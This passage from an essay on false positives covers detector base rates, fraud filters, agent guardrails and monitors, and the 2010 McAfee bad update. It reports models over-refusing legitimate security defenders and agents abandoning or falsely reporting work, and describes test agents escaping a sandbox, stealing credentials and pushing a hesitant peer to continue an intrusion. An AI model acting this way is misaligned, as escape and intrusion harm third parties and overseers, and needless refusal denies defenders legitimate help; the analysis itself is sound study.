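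1 − (1 − f)^n.

To stop no more than 1% of such agents, the guardrail could wrongly block only about one action in 20,000.

Some published false positive rates are per run and others are per action, which makes them hard to compare. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites earlier work on monitors that caught most attacks on AI agents but fired on 29.3% of benign runs. If each run contained 50 actions and errors were independent, a false positive rate of only 0.7% per action would produce that figure. *Parallax* (2026) reports on individual actions. In its default configuration, the guard it describes blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, but a guard that wrongly blocked 0.5% of legitimate actions would have a 78% chance of the same result.

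Independence is a strong assumption. In the strictest configuration of the *Parallax* test, the same guard blocked 18 of the 50 legitimate actions, and a single classifier caused 14 of these errors. Its developers had trained it to recognise malicious instructions hidden in text, but it misread ordinary file writes, deletions, emails and web requests as such instructions, each time with a confidence of 1.00. An agent that sends email might therefore trigger these errors much more often than one that mostly compiles code.

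This kind of correlation concentrates the errors without changing the average. If the guardrail misclassifies the kind of work that one agent in ten does, and wrongly blocks 5% of those agents' actions and none of anyone else's, the overall rate is still 0.5%. The guardrail then stops about 10% of legitimate agents instead of 63%, but it stops those agents in almost every session. They average ten blocks per session, and retrying is less likely to help because the kind of work they do triggers the blocks. A statistic for all users would make this system look better than the one with independent errors, although it is much worse for some users.

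One remedy is to act only on a second alarm. If errors are independent, this reduces the share of legitimate agents stopped within 200 actions from 63% to 26%, and waiting for a third alarm reduces it to 8%. With the concentrated errors just described, waiting for a second alarm barely helps, because nearly all the agents that trigger one false alarm also trigger another.

How much damage a delay allows depends on the type of harm. An intruder who scans a network and tries several tools gives the detector many chances. If each of five harmful actions has an independent 80% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 99.97% and the chance of at least two is 99.3%. But an agent can wipe a database with one command, and by the second alarm the data is gone. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies of this kind, which set a waiting time before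 the system responds. The paper treats them as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is expensive when attackers are rare, and ignoring the signals, which makes the detector pointless.

A system can also require two detectors to agree before flagging a session. If each has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent, together they will wrongly flag only 0.01% of legitimate sessions. In the example of a million sessions, precision rises from 1% to about 50%, and recall falls only to 98%. But two detectors that analyze the same commands tend to make the same mistakes. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false positives, about 5,000 remain, and precision is only 2%. The second detector therefore helps most if it uses different evidence, such as the user's request when the first analyzes only the commands.

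### What each error costs

The 50% precision target used so far is rough and arbitrary. Whether a policing system should act on a 1% chance of harm depends on what happens if it is wrong.

Let p be the probability that a session is harmful. Acting against a legitimate session costs C_false, and leaving a harmful one alone costs C_miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the system acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

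p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general principle that a system should choose the verdict with the lowest expected cost, even if another verdict is more likely to be true. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) repeats Elkan's example of a bank that may be right to refuse a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

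Suppose a harmful agent session that goes unnoticed costs $1,000,000 on average. The policing system can delete the agent and its work, which costs $50,000 if the agent was legitimate, or pause it until somebody has looked, which costs $500. If both prevent the same loss, the thresholds are 50,000 / 1,050,000, or 4.8%, for deletion and 500 / 1,000,500, or 0.05%, for a pause. In the example of a million sessions, a flagged session has a 0.98% chance of being harmful, which falls between the two:

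| Response to all 10,098 flagged sessions | Threshold | Cost of the false positives | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 4.8% | $500 million | $99 million |
| Pause | 0.05% | $5 million | $99 million |

A detector whose alarms are 99% false is therefore well worth having if it only pauses things, and ruinous if it deletes them.

If a pause prevents the whole loss, deletion is never the better first step, because it prevents no more and does more damage when the agent is harmless. Deleting first makes sense only if a pause sometimes fails, perhaps because the harmful agent has already copied itself elsewhere. Suppose a pause prevents only 90% of the loss while deletion prevents all of it. The system should then do nothing when the probability of harm is below roughly 0.06%, pause when it is between that and about 33%, and delete when it is higher.

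The rule also works in reverse, giving the ratio of harms that any threshold implies. Defender's default threshold of 90%, which at first let Bad Rabbit through, is right if a wrong block is nine times as harmful as a miss. That ratio may be reasonable even for ransomware, because a wrong verdict on a popular program could affect a great many customers at once, while a miss might last only until the sandbox results arrived.

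If false positives do enough harm compared with missed detections, a detector becomes useless. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* considered a classifier for malicious edits and assumed that wrongly flagging a good edit was worse than missing a malicious one. Once a wrong flag counted as more than 30 times as bad as a miss, the best threshold in the tests was 1, so the classifier could no longer usefully pick out vandalism.

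The harm from an error also varies from case to case. Deleting an empty test project matters little, while deleting a company's customer database may ruin the company. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each case can therefore have its own threshold. A single threshold will be too cautious in some cases and too aggressive in others.

The rule compares a cost ratio with a probability, so the detector's score has to be an actual probability. *To do or not to do* (2021) distinguishes calibrated probabilities from scores that only rank cases. If a detector is calibrated, then, for example, about 5% of the cases it gives a 5% probability of harm are harmful. The classifier in *Parallax* was badly miscalibrated, because it flagged harmless emails with a confidence of 1.00. No cost-based threshold could have cleared those emails, since 1.00 exceeds any such threshold.

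### Who pays for a refused payment

Card payments are a good test of the cost rule, because both kinds of error cost money and fraud filters make these decisions constantly. Datos Insights' *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026) puts the cost of wrong refusals at $213 billion worldwide in 2025, rising to $297 billion by 2029. For comparison, Apgar's *Chargebacks* (2026) reports that banks took back from merchants $34 billion in payments that cardholders disputed in 2025.

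These figures don't show that the filters do six times as much harm as the fraud they fight. The $34 billion is what remains after filtering, and without filters there would be much more fraud. It also includes disputes that have nothing to do with stolen cards. Many people whose card fails simply use another one, so the bank loses a payment that the shop still receives. Datos Insights also presents its estimate alongside its recommendation for more flexible approval rules.

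Merchants' own estimates are lower but still high. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) is based on a survey of 1,278 people who manage payments and fraud for online merchants. About 65% of merchants put their false positives at between 2% and 10% of orders, most of them towards the lower end. The average reported fraud rate was 3.5% of orders, up from 3.0% a year earlier. At that fraud rate, a merchant that wrongly refused 4% of its orders would refuse more honest orders than it received fraudulent ones. The false-positive figures are estimates because customers who give up after a refusal rarely prove that their orders were honest.

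Suppose a merchant receives a $100 order for goods that cost it $70. If the merchant refuses an honest customer, it loses its $30 margin. If it serves a thief and has to return the money, it loses the $70 of goods. It should refuse the order when the probability of fraud exceeds a threshold of 30 / (30 + 70), or 30%.

The threshold changes a lot depending on which costs are counted. Signifyd, which sells fraud protection, cites a LexisNexis study that found each dollar US retailers lose directly to fraud costs them about $5.13 in total. On that basis the stolen goods cost $359, and the threshold falls to about 8%. But the total includes operating costs, such as the fraud team's salaries, that refusing one more order would not reduce. If an honest customer is turned away and never comes back, and would have brought in another $200 of profit, the threshold rises from there to 39%.

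The party that decides often does not bear both costs in full. The bank that issued a card earns a small fee, called interchange, on each payment. Suppose it would earn $1 on the $100 order and has to cover any fraud itself. A wrong refusal costs it $1 and a missed fraud costs it $99, so its best threshold is 1%. For the bank and the merchant together, the costs are still $30 and $70, and the best threshold is still 30%. The bank will therefore refuse every payment with a fraud probability between 1% and 30%, although accepting them would leave the two better off overall.

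Issuers lose only a small share of the value of the purchases they wrongly refuse. BPC, which sells payment technology, estimates in *Banks losing $160,000 a year* (2026) that wrongly declined payments cost an average issuer about $160,000 a year in interchange. If interchange were 1%, that would correspond to $16 million in refused purchases. Issuers can also lose customers. Datos Insights reports that a third of financial institutions have lost between 2% and 5% of theirs over failed payments. But for some payments the merchant has to absorb the fraud, so the issuer has little to gain from refusing and may approve too much.

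The same reasoning applies to policing systems in general. If an operator loses something from misses but nothing from false positives, C_false is zero from its point of view. Its best threshold is then also zero, so it should flag everything that has any chance of being harmful. In practice complaints and lost customers prevent this, but they have little effect when the people affected have no other provider or no way to complain. MacKenzie lost six weeks of releases because of how Defender treated his software, while Microsoft lost very little. Similarly, the people Michigan's benefit-fraud system wrongly accused were the ones who had to pay for its errors.

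AI shopping agents make the problem worse, because fraud filters were designed to stop automated buyers. Payments Industry Intelligence's *AI agents expose a costly blind spot in fraud prevention* explains that filters have long used mouse movements, click paths and browsing sessions to distinguish customers from criminals. Agents move through a site quickly and with little visible human input, much like criminals' bots. Chargebacks911 (2026), a company that helps merchants with disputed payments, warns that merchants are already refusing legitimate purchases by agents "at scale". However, nobody seems to have published a measured rate, and companies that issue such warnings tend to sell products meant to solve the problem.

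Suppose 90% of fraudulent orders and 1% of honest ones show no sign of a human at the keyboard. With the survey's fraud rate of 3.5%, Bayes' theorem gives a 77% probability that an order without such signs is fraudulent, so a merchant with a 30% threshold should refuse it. Now suppose that agents place a fifth of all honest orders. About 21% of honest orders then show no sign of a human, and the probability that such an order is fraudulent drops to 14%. The merchant should now accept it unless other evidence counts against it. If the merchant keeps its old rule, it will refuse about a fifth of its honest orders, including all those placed by agents.

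Few merchants seem ready to accept payments from AI agents. In Visa's survey, 19% had a plan and the technology to do so. It is unclear who would pay if an agent bought the wrong thing or a criminal took control of it. Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, reports from an industry panel that liability remains one of the big unsolved questions. Until somebody settles it, merchants and banks have to guess C_miss, and a cautious guess leads to more refusals.

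### When nobody knows the base rate

One objection to all this is that nobody knows how many agent sessions are harmful. Axelsson had to assume an intrusion rate, the estimate that 15% of Twitter accounts were bots came from an earlier version of Botometer itself, and attackers change their behaviour as soon as a detector starts to work. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001), Elkan acknowledges part of the problem and points to a method he had developed with Bianca Zadrozny for estimating costs and probabilities when both are unknown.

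Rough estimates are often enough. In the example of a million sessions, pausing every flagged session is worthwhile if the odds of harm after a flag exceed 500 to 1,000,000. Since a flag multiplies the odds by 99, pausing is worthwhile if at least one session in about 200,000 is harmful. Deleting flagged sessions is worthwhile only if at least one in about 2,000 is. An operator who believes the true rate is between one in 5,000 and one in 100,000 is uncertain by a factor of twenty, but can still decide to pause flagged sessions and not delete them. An operator needs a better estimate only if their range includes one of the two break-even points.

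Subtracting the expected false positives from the number of flags gives an unreliable estimate of harmful sessions when harm is this rare, because a small error in the assumed false positive rate can be as large as the rate of harm itself. In the example, the detector flags 1.0098% of all sessions, and it would flag 1% if every session were legitimate. If the operator believes that the false positive rate is 1.01% instead of 1%, the estimated number of harmful sessions falls below zero. Checking a random sample by hand avoids this problem, but with one harmful session in 10,000, staff would have to read tens of thousands of sessions to find a few. Checking a sample of the flagged sessions is much easier and measures precision directly. This is enough to decide whether acting on the flags is worthwhile, but it doesn't show how many harmful sessions the detector misses.

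Base rates sometimes shift quickly. Signifyd reports that AI-driven card testing, in which criminals check which stolen card numbers still work, rose by 175% in the first four months of 2026 compared with a year earlier. If harmful agent sessions increased as much in the example, precision would rise from 1% to 2.6%, which would still justify pausing but not deletion. The cost rule's thresholds would stay the same because they depend only on costs. The probability that the detector assigns to a given piece of evidence would have to change, so an operator who notices a shift should recalibrate the detector and leave the threshold alone.

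Precision can also fall because the detector deters attackers. Suppose it works so well that most of them give up, and only two sessions in a million are now harmful. Precision falls to 0.02%, and by the calculation above even pausing flagged sessions is no longer worthwhile. But the attackers would return if the operator switched the detector off. The detector's benefit therefore includes the attacks it deters, which a count of true positives leaves out. Because deterred attacks leave no trace, an operator can use this argument to defend any number of false alarms. The operator could test the argument by relaxing the detector for a small random share of sessions and checking whether harm increases there, although attackers who cannot tell which sessions have the weaker check may not react.

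## When the judge is an AI model

AI models now make many of these judgements, often about requests and actions from other AI models. An AI judge often has no more evidence of intent than older detectors had, although it should be better at judging intent because it can read logs, commands and explanations that no signature would match.

### Refusals, classifiers and monitors

A trained refusal is part of the model itself. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and it then declines whatever resembles them. The refusal produces no score, so an operator cannot loosen it by moving a threshold. It can work very well against plain requests. In preliminary runs for *Parallax*, three models refused to propose any of the harmful actions in the test, with or without other protection. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, complied in a brief manual test.

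A separate classifier scores a model's input or output and blocks the exchange if the score is too high. The operator can retune the classifier or switch it off without changing the model. A block by the classifier may look the same to the user as a refusal the model was trained to give.

*Parallax* describes a layered monitor that approves or blocks each action an agent tries to take with its tools. Written rules settle the clearest cases in under a millisecond, then pattern rules and a trained classifier examine the rest. Cases that are still unclear go to an AI judge, which takes about two seconds, and occasionally to a human. The judge is a different model from the agent and sees only the type and content of the proposed action, not the conversation or a description of the task. This limits what a hijacked agent can use to influence it. The action could still contain text written to sway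 the judge, so the judge must repeat a random string in its answer. If the string is missing, the system blocks the action on the assumption that the text interfered with the judge.

Claude Code's automated check gives its judge more context by including the user's messages. OpenAI also uses monitors that read the reasoning an agent writes as it works. More context helps a judge recognise legitimate work, but gives a hijacked agent more ways to mislead the judge.

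### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to attack a flawed piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced the models' refusals of hacking tasks and left off the classifiers it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied their software packages and used it to get out.

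OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running on it searched outside services for solutions to the test. On 10 July they found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters, all without a human telling them to.

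Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes two uses of AI in the defence. Language models were already sorting the company's security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the intrusion. The intruding agents had carried out tens of thousands of actions from short-lived sandboxes, some of them decoys. Hugging Face then wanted its own AI agents to reconstruct the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events and list the credentials that the intruders had touched.

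Hugging Face first sent this material to leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the attackers' control servers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) from the Beijing company Z.ai. Hugging Face ran the model on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

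Some reports gave the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, a larger role than Hugging Face's own disclosure did, which mentions it only for the analysis after detection. AsiaOne's headline was *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), and Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, writes that the company used the model to detect the attack. Going by the disclosure, the refusals delayed the company while it was working out which credentials the attackers had, but did not let the attackers in. The disclosure does not give the length of the delay.

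Reading the log by hand would have been a poor substitute. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a later Hugging Face report on how AI attackers increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". Without their AI tools, defenders in such a case have no practical way to keep up.

The guardrails correctly detected attack material but misclassified its purpose. A log of an attack contains the attack itself, so a filter that examines only the text can barely distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Suppose it blocks 95% of attackers who submit live attack code and also 95% of investigators who submit logs of it. By Bayes' theorem, a block then multiplies the odds that the sender is an attacker by 95/95, or one, so the provider learns nothing new about the sender from the block.

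Hugging Face limited its conclusion, writing that "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own servers before an incident. Running the model there also keeps stolen credentials and the attackers' data in-house, which would be a good reason to do it even if hosted models refused nothing. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further. He told Forlini that during an incident a defender cannot have tools refusing to examine malicious code "or getting your account flagged". Hugging Face makes its money from open models, and Delangue had opposed restrictions on them before.

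### The dispute over strict filters

In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's threat research group Talos, Bianco (2026) complains more broadly about the friction security teams face when guardrails built for the general public obstruct their work. Each refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand, while an attacker can pick an open model with fewer restrictions or strip the safety training out of one. Hugging Face could switch models at short notice because hosting them is its business, but Bianco thinks most organisations could not have done so. He also argues that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders who accept the restrictions no longer get a much better model in return.

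These last two points are in tension. If open models are nearly as good as hosted ones, a defender who uses one loses little beyond the time spent setting it up. Refusals hurt defenders much more if hosted models are far better, but then the filters are also keeping something valuable from attackers. The complaint is strongest for organisations that lack the hardware or staff to run a model themselves, though even they have alternatives, since Cisco Talos suggests rented model services and hybrid arrangements as well as private ones. Talos also gives advice that seems good whichever side is right about filters: security teams should measure how often their models refuse, because an update by the provider could break a defensive routine overnight.

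The case for strict filters rests on the harm that could follow when a filter misses a malicious request. According to the University of Maryland, Anthropic's Mythos model produced working exploits 181 times in a test on the Firefox browser, while its predecessor did so twice. The Conway Daily Sun reports that Anthropic postponed the release of Mythos after the model found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. One criminal with unrestricted use of such a model might do more damage than wrongly refusing a great many analysts would.

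OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the guardrails in OpenAI's products would have detected the July intrusion as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement after the fact, but it is plausible because other guardrails blocked Hugging Face's investigation for containing the same commands.

The US government has also made the consequences of a miss more serious. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the government used export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after hearing of a jailbreak (a way around the guardrails) that affected how Fable handled hacking tasks. It also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its guardrails. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes an executive order of 2 June that set up federal screening of selected models for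 up to 30 days before release.

A provider in this position may lose a product launch over a miss but only one annoyed customer over a false positive. Like a bank that has to cover card fraud, it will choose a lower threshold for flagging than is best for everyone overall. Competition pushes providers toward a higher threshold. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, responded to the Hugging Face case by saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. AsiaOne describes fears that the guardrails will drive customers to Chinese companies. If many customers did leave, false positives would cost the providers a lot of money too.

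### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured false refusals by AI models in 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computers against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, so every refusal was a false positive. The models refused 291 requests (12.2%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

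All three models date from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current ones. Bianco thinks guardrails have tightened since then as models have become better at hacking. The count is also generous, because it includes vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional as well as flat refusals, and software identified all of these by their wording.

The rates differed greatly by task:

| Task | Requests refused |
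|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The last row seems to conflict with the Hugging Face case, where the hosted models refused to analyse logs. Perhaps the students' logs were mostly harmless records, while Hugging Face's were full of working attack code. If so, a defender who tested a model on ordinary logs would have seen no sign of the problem before a real attack.

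The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", against 11.2% of the others. But they were responding to more than individual words. Campbell and colleagues trained one classifier to predict refusals from only the suspicious words and claims of authority, and it did little better than guessing. Another, which used a numerical representation of the whole request, ranked a refused request above an answered one about 83% of the time. The models seem to have learned to refuse requests that are close in meaning to harmful ones, and much defensive work involves such requests.

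Most surprisingly, the models refused more often when students said they were authorised, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending team. The models refused 21.8% of these requests and 11.6% of the rest. People may be more likely to explain themselves when a request is sensitive, which could account for the whole difference. To test this, Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of authorisation, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. But they appear to have reworded only the requests that the models had refused, so the rate could not have risen, and asking again in any words might have lowered it somewhat.

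The highest refusal rate in the study was 50%, for requests with both suspicious words and a claim of authority. Going by the published percentages, there were only about ten such requests, and the models refused five.

Campbell and colleagues regard the models' response to such claims as a failure, but it may be reasonable, since anyone can type one. Only about 5% of the defenders' requests contained such a claim. If 20% of attackers' requests do, the claim multiplies the odds of an attack by about four, and more suspicion is justified. The study included no attackers' requests, so it cannot settle this. The effect on an honest defender is the same either way, because nothing he writes in the request can prove who he is.

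Automated defenders may be worse off than human ones, who can rephrase a refused request or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might fail without notice and report the job complete, leaving the system exposed. Operators also commonly begin an agent's instructions by stating its role and authority, and statements of this kind were associated with more refusals in the study.

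### Verified access for defenders

If a request cannot show who sent it, the provider can vet people and organisations beforehand. Under a verified-access programme, approved accounts can do security work that the provider's guardrails would otherwise block. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the intrusion and invited other defenders to apply. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is narrower. Futurium's *Weaponized at Birth* describes it as a way for a "tightly vetted cohort" of infrastructure partners to scan and patch code with Mythos.

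Such a programme works by changing the base rate. Suppose that, among accounts submitting live attack code, one unknown account in 100 belongs to an attacker but only one verified account in 10,000 does, and that helping an attacker does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a defender. Refusing then does less expected harm than helping when the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The provider should therefore refuse the unknown accounts, at 1%, and serve the verified ones, at 0.01%, even if both send identical text.

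Vetted access leaves out people who did not apply in time or could not qualify. Even Hugging Face, a well-known company, got access only after the attack. An organisation that discovers an intruder at the weekend needs access within minutes, so it has to have approval beforehand, along with the spare model that Hugging Face recommends. Volunteers who maintain software that others depend on, small firms without a security department and students like those in the competition may have little to show a vetting team. If filters are strict for everyone without approval, these people get the refusals meant for attackers. In OpenAI's statement on the incident, Delangue called for broad access "for every defender, everywhere", which no vetted programme can offer.

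Verification also makes an account more valuable to thieves. In October, Poireault (2026) reported in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* that a breach at the coding-agent project OpenCode may have exposed users' access keys for all three companies' models. If a provider relaxes its guardrails for a verified account, anyone who steals the account's key may get the relaxed guardrails too. The one in 10,000 assumed above would then be too low, and the provider would need to keep monitoring verified accounts for sudden changes in use.

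### Guardrails on an agent's actions

Guardrails on agents have to stop a bad step without ruining the rest of the job. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, tested whether written rules could do this. They condensed 461 records of coding agents going wrong into 15 guardrails, each covering when it applies, what to avoid, any exceptions and what to do instead. One forbids altering a failing test so that it passes, unless the task is to correct the test. The agent reads the relevant rules before acting and applies them itself, and nothing intercepts its actions if it ignores them.

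Claude Code, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, ran 100 tasks three times with the guardrails and three times without. Each task mixed legitimate steps with one planted trap, such as an unsafe request or a file that did not exist. Abnormal behaviour in the table includes going beyond the task, damaging the working environment and inventing results.

| Outcome, as a share of 300 runs | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
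|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Trap handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work needlessly refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Everything right | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The guardrails clearly helped on these tasks. In 100 of the 129 runs where they prevented abnormal behaviour, they did so without losing any legitimate work. Completed work fell from 49% to 42%. This fall was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 3, so a serious loss is still possible. Needless refusals certainly occurred, although the three reviewers could see which runs had used the guardrails.

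It is harder to tell how this would apply to ordinary work, because every task contained a trap. Where traps are rare, there is much less abnormal behaviour to prevent, so guardrails could do more harm than good if agents still abandoned legitimate work in a fifth of runs. But agents might abandon it less often. Dai and Wang found that they tended to give up on the remaining steps after a guardrail blocked one, and guardrails would have fewer steps to block in tasks without traps.

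In *Parallax*, a single classifier caused 14 of the 18 wrong blocks under the strict configuration. The default configuration exempts seven types of action from this classifier and sends them to the AI judge instead, which cleared all the legitimate ones. However, of 280 attacks, the default configuration let through three that the strict configuration stopped. New attacks might make this trade-off less favorable than it looks, because the developer found gaps in the rules during testing and filled them before recording these results.

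The other four errors came from the AI judge, which blocked commands it could not interpret without knowing the task. Both configurations treat these commands the same way. *Parallax* attributes the difference in results to randomness in the judge, which blocked the commands in one run and allowed them in another. Another run of the default configuration might therefore block up to four of the 50 legitimate actions in the test, or 8%. When a judge gives different answers to the same question, the owner of a blocked agent cannot tell whether to change the agent or try again. The inconsistency is also a problem for the operator, because an attacker can retry a blocked command until the judge allows it.

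A guard that checks exactly the right facts can avoid such errors. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* tested guards that recheck an action just before it takes effect, in case something changed while the agent was planning. For example, an agent might decide to put a dataset into use after seeing that it has passed validation. If somebody then adds an audit note, the record gets a new version number but the action is still safe, whereas withdrawing the validation would make it unsafe.

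In 1,600 scripted cases where the change was harmless, a guard that reacted to any change in the system blocked every action. A second guard, which reacted only to a new version of the record, blocked 80%. A third, which checked whether the data was still valid and the agent still had permission, blocked none. All three stopped every action that had become unsafe under the researchers' written conditions. But when the researchers added five hazards that those conditions did not cover, the third guard missed all five.

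Developers can write a fairly complete list of conditions for putting data into use, but not for a task like investigating an intrusion, so they use AI judges for such tasks despite the judges' errors.

### Agents as judges of their peers

Agents increasingly work in groups, where each could in principle watch the others. The July intrusion offers some evidence of how well this works. OpenAI had set up the agents to work separately, but they left messages for one another on the package server, then shared credentials and divided the work. Some recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task. When one of them paused, another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a deadline. OpenAI concluded that the agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from their peers. The agents were too lenient as judges of each other, but they had reduced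 safeguards and a common aim, and nobody had asked them to police anything.

Agents that did police each other could also make the opposite error and accuse honest peers. Suppose that 20 agents each judge the other 19, and that each wrongly accuses an honest peer 1% of the time. If all 20 are honest, a round of 380 judgements produces about four false accusations. If one accusation is enough to exclude an agent and the errors are independent, each honest agent has a 17% chance of being excluded in each round.

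Requiring a majority of the 19 agents to agree would reduce this almost to zero, again if their errors are independent. They may well not be, because agents that run on the same model tend to misread the same things, and agents that read each other's messages can pass an accusation along. If every agent endorses any accusation it sees, the rate returns to the full 17% despite the majority rule, and each false accusation appears to have unanimous support. OpenAI observed agents readily adopting other agents' goals, which suggests that this is a real danger.

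The risk of false positives also depends on what the agents look for. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists parallel execution and repeated actions among the signs of an AI-driven attack. These signs may help a security team recognise that an intruder is a machine, but they would be nearly useless as grounds for one agent to accuse another, because honest agents also work in parallel and repeat actions. Codex, for example, repeated its blocked download of Python several times.

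*Parallax* avoids contagious accusations by preventing its subordinate agents from messaging each other directly and having one independent monitor judge all their actions. But the monitor's AI judge did not know what the four blocked commands were for, while a peer working on the same project might have.

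## How one wrong verdict spreads, and how it is undone

If a single monitor judges every agent, agents can't spread accusations among themselves, but each of the monitor's mistakes can affect all of them at once. Antivirus companies have had this problem for decades, because one vendor's verdict can reach millions of computers within hours.

### The same error rate with a much worse worst day

Suppose 10,000 companies use the same harmless program, and each has its own reviewer with a 0.1% chance of wrongly blocking it. If the reviewers err independently, about ten companies lose the program on average, and it is very rare for more than 25 to lose it. Now suppose all 10,000 companies rely on one automated filter with the same error rate. The average is still ten, but there is a 99.9% chance that no company loses the program and a 0.1% chance that all of them do.

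In general, if each of N systems has a probability f of a wrong block, and ρ is the correlation between any two of these errors, the number of wrong blocks has the variance

N × f × (1 − f) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

In the example, the standard deviation is about 3 companies with independent errors and 316 with a shared filter. A correlation of just 0.01, too small to notice when comparing two companies, raises it to 32.

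Even if both arrangements produce the same number of errors on average, errors that happen together usually do more harm. A hospital that loses its computers can send patients to a nearby hospital, unless that one has lost its computers too. Repair staff can also handle ten broken sites more easily than 10,000. But people notice a shared error quickly, and one correction may fix it for everyone, whereas ten scattered victims each have to find the error and get it corrected, as MacKenzie did. Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, since they may follow the same manual.

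Verdicts can spread through shared data as well as through a vendor's own updates. In February 2026, a supplier of reputation data misclassified a single file hash, which caused false alarms for customers of the security company SentinelOne. According to SentinelOne's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026), the company corrected its global reputation feed by hand and sent an allowlist to all the machines it protected. Some alerts could continue on a machine until it checked in and received the allowlist.

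Many antivirus products also share a detection engine, the component that decides whether a file is malicious. AV-Comparatives, an independent testing laboratory, tested 20 consumer products in March 2026 for its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), and ten of them used one of just three engines. The test's appendix, *Details of False Alarms* (2026), lists the harmless programs that each product flagged. Avast, AVG and Norton, which share an engine, flagged the same nine. F-Secure and TotalAV flagged the same 19. A user who doubted Norton's verdict on one of those nine programs and scanned it with AVG would have got the same wrong verdict.

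Products with different engines also gave the same verdict surprisingly often. Fifteen of the 20 products, using eight engines between them, flagged a package called Thinkgrinder. Some vendors copy one another's verdicts, but a harmless file may also have features that any engine would flag as suspicious.

### McAfee's update of 21 April 2010

The antivirus company McAfee sent its customers a file of new virus definitions, called a DAT, almost every day. Version 5958 contained a signature for W32/Wecorl.a, malware that attacks Windows system files and memory. The signature also matched the clean copy of svchost.exe in Windows XP Service Pack 3, a core file that runs many of Windows' background services, including some that handle networking.

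McAfee's software quarantined or deleted the file. Writing that day for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks internet threats, Bruneau (2010) reported in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* that affected computers kept restarting and lost all network access. Some also lost the use of USB devices, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*.

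McAfee released a corrected version, 5959, the same day. It prevented further damage but did not restore the missing file, and computers without a network connection couldn't download it. Many companies managed their antivirus software through a central McAfee tool, ePolicy Orchestrator, which had helped spread the bad update but could not reach the disconnected machines to undo it.

Technicians therefore had to visit the broken computers. ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010) reproduces McAfee's instructions, which were to download a repair tool on a working computer, carry it to each broken one and run it there, in Windows' minimal "safe mode" if necessary. The tool suppressed the false detection, then looked for a spare copy of svchost.exe in two other Windows folders and finally in quarantine. The file was therefore often still on the computer's disk, but the computer could not restore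 it on its own. One of Bruneau's readers repaired some computers remotely with a startup script, but only where svchost.exe was still in place.

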